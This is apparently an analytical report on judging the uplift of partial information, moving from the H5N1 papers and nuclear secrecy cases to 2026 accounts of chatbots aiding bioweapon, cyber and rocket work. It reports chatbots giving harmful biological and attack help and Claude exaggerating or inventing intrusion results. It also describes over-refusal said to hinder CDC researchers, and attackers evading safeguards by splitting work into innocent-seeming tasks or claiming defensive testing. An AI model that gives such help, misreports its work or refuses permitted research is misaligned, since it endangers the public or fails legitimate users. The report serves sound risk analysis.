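In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu might spread among people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands sent his results to the journal *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent his to *Nature*. The natural virus rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

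The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of independent experts, what the journals should do with the papers. In December, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the research, announced the board's advice in its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). The board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The vote was unanimous, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, and members worried mainly about deliberate misuse and less about accidents in laboratories that copied the work. The board had no power over the journals, but CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) described the government's request as unprecedented.

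In effect, the board was recommending a high-level answer. Its members explained in *Adaptations of Avian Flu Virus Are a Cause for Concern* (2012) that they felt a duty to do no harm but also saw clear benefits in warning the world about the threat. Before this research, scientists had not known whether the virus could evolve to spread between mammals. The finding that it could allowed health officials to prepare, but anyone with bad intentions also learnt that it was possible. They did not have to wait for the journals, because NIH described the finding in the same statement that announced the plan to withhold the details.

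The plan depended on a secure way of passing the details to scientists and health officials who needed them. The government said it was working on one but had none by February 2012, when 22 experts met at the World Health Organization in Geneva and called for full publication. Butler called this outcome unexpected in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. In March the board considered revised versions of both papers and heard new evidence, some of it secret. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

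The 12 thought nobody could misuse Fouchier's paper in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. They expected the details to help officials who track flu in animals and plan vaccine stocks, and feared that withholding them would damage cooperation with other countries. The six believed the viruses did appear to have both properties, so the paper was "immediately and directly enabling". They doubted the details would help public health soon, since flu surveillance was too weak to catch such a virus before it spread, and strains in nature might evolve differently from those in a laboratory.

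Ken Berns, a board member, gave a more practical explanation in *One Study, Two Paths*. He said there was no good international system for sending the details to people who needed them, and no agency would take on the job. CTV News reported that Michael Osterholm, one of the six, complained in a letter that the meeting's agenda did not encourage a balanced reconsideration.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in full in May 2012 and *Science* did the same with Fouchier's in June, so nobody found out whether the shortened versions would have helped anyone repeat the work. The dispute is better evidence of how hard it is to judge what a text enables people to do. Eighteen experts read the full method, discussed it with the researchers and still disagreed about whether someone could soon misuse it. A grader who sees only a model's reply has much less information than they had.

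AI developers have one advantage over the board, because they can give verified users more detail through trusted-access programmes. The US government failed to set up a similar system in time.

### Three physicists and a library

In 1964 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began a secret project, the Nth Country Experiment, to find out whether a country without access to nuclear secrets could design a bomb. Two young physicists, later joined by a third, tried to produce a credible design from published material. They had computer support but were supposed to avoid contact with classified information. The project ended in 1967. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government records, says the work took three "man years".

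How well they did is uncertain. A State Department notice called the design workable, and a senior Livermore scientist told the physicists that the bomb would have been about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, accepts that someone could design a crude weapon but argues that there is no evidence that this design would have worked. Government censors have removed most of Livermore's evaluation, but the surviving passages show that the reviewers' calculations disagreed with the team's predictions and that the reviewers thought the team was overconfident.

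All three participants had doctorates in physics, and James Frank, who edited the project's report, placed them in the top quarter of American physicists with that degree. Asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, he suggested that they could not. The team also had to produce only a design, not the nuclear material. The report put the cost of a plant to make the material at about $60 million, plus around $10 million a year to run it.

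The experiment measured what people could do with public sources, the baseline for any calculation of uplift. If a team this able could get a working design from a library, withholding general facts would have slowed it but might not have stopped it. No second team received hints, so the experiment can't show how much time a hint would have saved.

Livermore's managers worried about hints. They required the physicists to communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" could reveal information. For example, a weapons designer who looked startled at a wrong idea would have helped the team rule it out.

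According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), the rules also let the physicists describe a test in writing, and anonymous bomb designers would calculate the result and send it back. The team therefore received information fitted to its own plan, as someone does when asking an AI model follow-up questions, so the experiment was not purely a test of what a library can provide.

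### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, asked the US Department of Energy to check the accuracy of an article about how hydrogen bombs work. Its author, freelance journalist Howard Morland, said he had used only unclassified sources. The department offered to help rewrite the technical passages so that the magazine could publish the rest. The magazine refused, and the government went to court. The government was asking for something like a partial answer, since it objected only to certain technical material.

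In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren barred *The Progressive* magazine from publishing the technical material in its article on the hydrogen bomb. He thought the article could speed up a medium-sized country's work on the bomb by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes large industrial facilities and skilled scientists. To show how much one concept can matter, he cited French physicists of the late 1930s who had overlooked an elementary point about chain reactions, a mistake no other nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

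The help Warren described is like a general remark about a broken clock that rules out most of the possible faults. His account of how a concept can save time is persuasive, but it was a prediction based on conflicting expert statements. He also doubted that the information was easy to find, partly because only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first successful American test. The cost of the industry needed to build the bomb could explain the small number just as well.

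Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it. After another newspaper published a letter from a private citizen, Charles Hansen, the government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in November. The court case may have hastened the disclosure by making it clear to everyone that there was a secret worth looking for.

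### Harmless pieces and the mosaic idea

The government argued that it could restrict even public information once someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it into something harmful. Secrecy law calls the general form of this argument the mosaic theory, which holds that pieces of information that may be harmless separately could be useful to an enemy when combined.

Warren emphasised the skill needed to piece the information together. Morland had to recognise which information was relevant, and either ask the right questions or guess correctly. Warren compared this with the work of the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a magazine photograph. On this view, an author can add something dangerous just by selecting and arranging published facts.

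Mathematics supports part of the mosaic theory, since answers that reveal nothing separately can reveal a good deal together. But officials can use the theory to justify withholding almost anything. A hundred harmless facts form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. An official can nearly always imagine a combination in which a given fact would matter, and can refuse to describe the combination because that would reveal the secret. Nobody outside the government can then challenge the claim. *The Progressive* could not read one of Warren's later rulings in its own case because the ruling was classified.

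The Department of Energy still withholds even the list of public sources that the Livermore physicists used. The list has some value to a weapons designer because it saves searching through the rest of the published literature. A good university syllabus saves the same kind of work, so this reasoning would justify classifying it too.

An AI developer that applied the mosaic theory to single answers could refuse almost any question about science. It would be easier to defend a policy of restricting answers only once one person had gathered enough of them to combine into something hazardous. That would spare most students and engineers, but it would work only if the developer could monitor what each person collects.

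### What an idea can convey without data

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes data hazards from idea hazards. A data hazard is specific information that creates risk, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard is a general idea that creates risk even without a detailed specification. Safe completion is designed mainly to withhold dangerous data, but a high-level answer may still reveal that something is possible, which approach works or which part specialists find difficult.

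Just knowing that something is possible can change how long a person keeps trying. Suppose an antique dealer thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that a desk has a hidden drawer. The drawer could be behind any of 20 panels, and each takes an hour to check. If she checks ten panels and finds nothing, the chance that the desk has a drawer falls to about 1 in 19, so she may well stop. If she knew that the maker always fitted such a drawer, she would conclude that it was behind one of the other ten panels, and she would carry on and find it without being told where to look.

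The Livermore physicists had an advantage over the scientists who built the first atomic bomb. "We knew it could work," David Dobson, one of the Livermore physicists, said later, as Nautilus reports. Everyone had known this since 1945, so keeping designs secret could not have removed the advantage. The main conclusion of the bird flu papers, by contrast, was new when NIH announced it.

Most of what a model says in a general overview has been public for years, so the overview seldom reveals for the first time that something can be done. It is more likely to reveal which of several known approaches is worth pursuing. The court case over Morland's article concerned roughly this kind of information, which is more specific than a bare idea but much less detailed than a blueprint. OpenAI's ban on "strategic insights" also seems to target information at this level of detail, where Bostrom's two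 categories are hardest to separate.

### How a model differs from a publication

A journal article is the same for every reader, but a model can fit its answer to what a user says they have tried. Even a vague reply may then give the user a clue, like a raised eyebrow at Livermore. Suppose a user describes four plans, and the model answers freely about three but cautiously about the fourth. The user may guess that the fourth is the one worth pursuing. That guess could be wrong, since the model may have reacted only to the wording.

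A model can also do some of the work that Warren credited to Morland. Its overview may pick out the relevant facts for a person who couldn't identify them alone. For both reasons, the historical cases could understate what partial answers leak.

Other differences make a model's partial answers less risky than a published paper. A provider can tighten its policy the next day or close an account, but a journal cannot withdraw an article from everyone who has read it. The bird flu papers also contained new findings that specialists had reviewed, while a model's answer mostly rearranges older knowledge and may be wrong.

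The readers whom officials feared also had more ability and money than most chatbot users. Warren was thinking of a country with its own scientists and factories, and Livermore chose physicists with doctorates. Such readers can often fill in what a general account leaves out, so we can learn more from these cases about trained people than about beginners. Morland comes closest to an amateur, but he specialised in writing about energy and nuclear weapons, and he didn't have to build a bomb, only explain it.

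## Expert reviews and records of real use

Anyone can read a published paper and judge how dangerous it is, but outsiders learn about a chatbot's answers only if the user shares the conversation or someone with access to the provider's records describes them. In 2026, specialists showed journalists what models had told them, and Anthropic and people who had worked at AI companies described what real users had asked for.

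### What specialists showed a newspaper

The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (April 2026) gives the fullest account of specialists' own tests. Scientists shared more than a dozen chatbot conversations with the newspaper. Some of these scientists work for AI companies, testing for catastrophic risks.

David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University who has advised the US government on biological threats, tested one company's chatbot in the summer of 2025, before its release. He said it explained how to change a pathogen so that known treatments would fail, then described where to release it and how to avoid getting caught. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he told The New York Times. The company then added some safeguards, but Relman thought they were insufficient.

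Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, shared his conversations with three chatbots. Google's Gemini ranked pathogens by how much they could damage livestock farming. Claude gave him a recipe for a new toxin that would sterilise rodents, and Esvelt thought a biologist could adapt it to people fairly easily. ChatGPT refused to model the spread of biological material because the information would be too easy to misuse, but then modelled how pollen would drift over a large city.

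Another scientist, who stayed anonymous, asked a Google research tool for a protocol to make a virus that had once caused a pandemic. Some of the 8,000-word response was wrong, but he thought it could still have helped someone significantly.

The companies said none of these conversations contained enough detail for a person to cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said plausible-sounding text is very different from what someone would need to act. An OpenAI spokesperson said the pollen example did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". Google said its biologists had found that the Gemini conversations with Esvelt were harmless and that the information in them was public. It added that its newest models would refuse the more serious requests, including the one for the virus protocol.

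Sanderford's point has some support from the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices with good models rarely finished the work. The other replies are claims about uplift or about what is already public, and no company published a comparison that would test them. Google's remark about its newest models may mean that the older model broke Google's policy, or that Google has since made the policy stricter.

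### What an expert brings to the conversation

Experts know what to ask, and they can recognise a good answer. They can pick out the one useful sentence in a long reply and ignore the mistakes around it, while a beginner may follow one of the mistakes. An expert's transcript can therefore look more dangerous than the same exchange would be if a beginner had it. Relman's account is the most worrying partly because this objection applies to it least. If the chatbot included parts of the plan without being asked, a user did not have to know enough to ask for them.

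Outsiders also cannot check this account. Relman has a confidentiality agreement with the company and did not name the chatbot, and The New York Times withheld the pathogen's name and other details at his request. There are good reasons for this, but readers cannot tell whether the plan would have worked or how much of it was already published. They also don't know how many conversations the scientists held to get the ones they shared. A dozen alarming replies in 20 attempts would suggest a much more common problem than a dozen in 5,000.

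The parties involved are not neutral either. Esvelt has warned about synthetic biology for years and wants companies to restrict much more biological information to approved users. The newspaper discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, and the companies are defending products they sell.

The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, an expert on biological weapons, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan, because they may find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make it. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could assemble something as intricate as a virus, but he also worried about experienced people.

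Kuhn's and Palacios's concern fits the guess that general advice helps trained people most. The biology trials mostly tested novices, so they neither confirm nor contradict that guess. But the seven specialists, like the graders in the benchmark studies, judged only text.

In one case in the article, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician in August 2025 and accused him of trying to extract a lethal toxin for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. A lead investigator told The New York Times that the man had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI, relying on public reports, said he had looked for information that was already online. That may be true, but the models could still have saved him a lot of searching.

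### Hundreds of ChatGPT users

The Wall Street Journal reported on 25 July 2026 that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). Its investigation drew on current and former employees of AI companies, policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons. Specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate".

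The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that, according to employees, some users received step-by-step guides that a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell the authorities, and CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) notes that no US law required it to. OpenAI said it contacts law enforcement when it considers a threat credible.

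According to Herald Business, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company's safety measures had become "significantly stronger". The spokesperson said OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or plans that could hurt people, and tests every model before release. The company also said it can identify and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information. The suspensions partly support that claim, but they came after the users had received their answers.

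The figure of "hundreds" is hard to interpret. Pearl dates the questions to the summer of 2025, while The Decoder says they have arrived since that summer, so the figure may cover a few months or a whole year. It includes only people OpenAI knew about, and nobody has said how many of them received a dangerous answer. Some may have been curious or testing the model. CybersecAsia says it is unclear whether users who asked other companies' chatbots similar questions meant harm.

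Even an accurate answer does not necessarily give uplift. Pearl thinks reliable books are probably still more dangerous than chatbots. He cites a report that members of Boko Haram, an armed group in Nigeria, asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, practised a good deal and then used the motorcycles in a successful attack. He points out that a motocross manual would probably have helped them too. This case lies outside biology, chemistry and cyber security, but it is a rare report of harmless-sounding advice contributing to a real attack.

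The Journal also reported a dispute inside OpenAI about how often its models should refuse. According to The Decoder, executives told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because that would block health researchers. Digital Trends adds that public-health workers and drug developers rely on the models, and that Claude's restrictions reportedly hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during an outbreak.

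The executives' concern was reasonable, but it does not explain the worst answers. OpenAI's published rules forbid step-by-step help with weapons or poisons, however freely the company answers ordinary biology questions. Reluctance to refuse would have more effect on milder answers, such as overviews and general explanations. The accounts of the investigation describe no such answers, so the investigation is much better evidence about full answers that the model failed to refuse than about partial ones.

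The Decoder reports that OpenAI rated GPT-5 high-risk in biology in summer 2025, then lowered the rating that autumn, although employees kept finding problematic replies. Digital Trends notes that the later GPT-5.6 models have the High rating.

### Five research programmes that used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biology that could support weapons development. In each case, the users were in places where Anthropic does not offer its service, and they hid their location. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries. To its knowledge, no company had previously published evidence of this kind about its own platform.

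| Subject | Who was asking | Help that Claude gave | What the safeguards blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mosquito-borne virus | Virologists using another company's platform, for work at a military institute | Later, editing of research documents | All the exchanges about the original grant application |
| Bird flu | A researcher in a credible institution | Study design, data analysis and editing | High-risk work on the stronger models |
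| Poxviruses | A reseller's customer, for a state-associated laboratory | A whole grant application | Nothing in the grant application |
| Venoms | A researcher in a state-supported programme | A catalogue of venom molecules and software to optimise them | Very little |
| Toxins and viral proteins | A researcher in a national programme | Computer redesign of toxins, and progress reports | Very little |

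The first case involved gain-of-function research, which alters an organism so that it gains a new or stronger property. The grant application proposed to study changes that would help the virus spread and evade immunity. Anthropic's classifier blocked it. The company then found that the platform served dozens of life scientists and had begun using a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. Claude later helped edit documents from the same research, which described the changes to the virus as losses of function rather than gains.

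The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher used only two of its weakest models. Anthropic estimates that the uplift was limited and was mostly clerical help with analysis and planning. That is plausible for weak models, but Anthropic was judging its own product and had no comparison group. The researcher's group probably had physical access to virus samples, which few participants in a novice trial would have.

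In the poxvirus case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete application, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and contingency plans. The classifier allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Anthropic points out that the findings would be equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the virus.

The venom and toxin projects went ahead largely unhindered, which Anthropic says was intended. The classifier is meant to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these researchers were experts designing new molecules, mostly for medical purposes. In the last case, the researcher told Claude to describe a toxin and some viral proteins vaguely in official progress reports. This vagueness is a reason for suspicion, though scientists also keep unpublished work from rivals.

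Anthropic could not establish what any of these people intended. It describes them as working scientists and does not claim that they meant harm. It also notes that researchers may not know the purpose of their own work. Most of the thousands of staff at Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Hiding one's location is weak evidence of a harmful aim, because an innocent scientist in an unsupported country would also have to hide theirs to use Claude.

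Press coverage made the findings sound firmer than they were. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes about 35 research efforts, found in a 30-day search, as potentially concerning. Anthropic says most of the 35 were ordinary civilian science and only some had notable dual-use potential. It also says the five cases are not evidence that people using Claude pose an imminent biological threat. It uses them to argue for checking who users are and keeping some of their data, which businesses had resisted.

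### Attacks made of ordinary-looking tasks

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-documented case in cyber security. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators divided the attack into technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own, and told Claude that the work was defensive testing.

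Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. Anthropic eventually detected the activity because it was so persistent, then took ten days to map the campaign, banning accounts as it found them.

The share of work a model does does not measure uplift. A state-sponsored group could presumably have carried out some of these intrusions with its own staff, so Claude may have added more speed and scale than new ability. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. People had to check its results, which used up some of the time it saved.

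Anthropic's account warrants caution because the company could see only what the group did with Claude. Its report does not name the victims or list technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could check their own records for. Anthropic did publish such traces for some of its 2026 cases. MITRE, which keeps a public catalogue of cyber attacks, lists the campaign but is more careful about attribution, calling the group a "likely" China-linked espionage actor.

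Two of Anthropic's 2026 cases about conventional weapons show the same pattern, which Anthropic says is hard to catch because each request seems mundane. In one, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and spread the work over many sessions so that none showed its full purpose. Anthropic blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude to help find out why. In the other, a buyer in Russia used Claude for quote requests, tender documents and supplier searches to obtain goods for customers in government and defence.

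These users wanted finished work from Claude more than explanations. In most of the cyber operations that Anthropic described in September 2026, the model carried out or coordinated the attack. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that attackers were using AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations. These were the accounts with enough detail to analyse, so they may not represent banned accounts in general, let alone attackers Anthropic never noticed.

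### Sorting the cases

The table sorts each case by the kind of failure it most likely shows. Some entries are uncertain because the developers keep their detailed policies secret.

| Case | Kind of failure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Relman's attack plan | Application failure, probably | Major developers' published rules forbid such help, but the product was still in testing |
| Google's virus protocol | Application failure, probably | Google says its newest models would refuse |
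| ChatGPT's pollen model | Application failure, probably | ChatGPT gave much the same help that it had just declined to give |
| Gemini's livestock ranking | Undetermined, possibly line failure | Google defends the answer and Esvelt considers it dangerous |
| Claude's rodent toxin | Undetermined, possibly line failure | Anthropic disputes that it would enable anyone to act |
| The Gujarat arrest | Undetermined | Neither the answers nor their effect are public |
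| ChatGPT's step-by-step guides | Application failure | OpenAI's published rules forbid them |
| Boko Haram's motorcycles | Possibly line failure | The advice was probably permitted, but a book might have done as well |
| Mosquito-borne virus | Undetermined, possibly accumulation | Claude refused one part and later helped with another, and a competitor's model was available |
| Bird flu | Undetermined, possibly line failure | Lighter safeguards on weak models let the work through, with limited uplift |
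| Poxviruses, venoms and toxins | Undetermined, possibly line failure | The classifier allowed the work by design, but nobody has shown a harmful aim |
| GTG-1002 | Accumulation | Tasks that looked legitimate separately made up an intrusion |
| Rocket software in Yemen | Accumulation, with some blocked requests | No single session showed the purpose |
| The Russian buyer | Accumulation | Each request was ordinary |

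None of these cases is a confirmed failure of the line between allowed and blocked answers. Anthropic says its classifier allowed the poxvirus, venom and toxin research, but nobody has shown that Claude's answers made a harmful act more likely to succeed. The Boko Haram report comes closest to showing this, although nobody knows how well the group would have done with a manual instead.

The accumulation cases are easier to identify because an intrusion or a rocket test is an event that someone can trace back to its parts. They differ from the accumulation of partial answers because Claude mostly completed each task in full, since the task appeared harmless. Models withhold more in biology, where the case closest to accumulation is the mosquito-borne virus. Most of the detail that Claude would not give in that case presumably came from elsewhere, if it came at all.

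Hardly any of the answers in the table were the high-level kind that safe completion is meant to produce. Such answers may seldom help anyone, but they would be rare in these records even if they often did. Journalists and testers look for shocking replies, and a provider's monitoring seldom picks out someone who received only permitted overviews.
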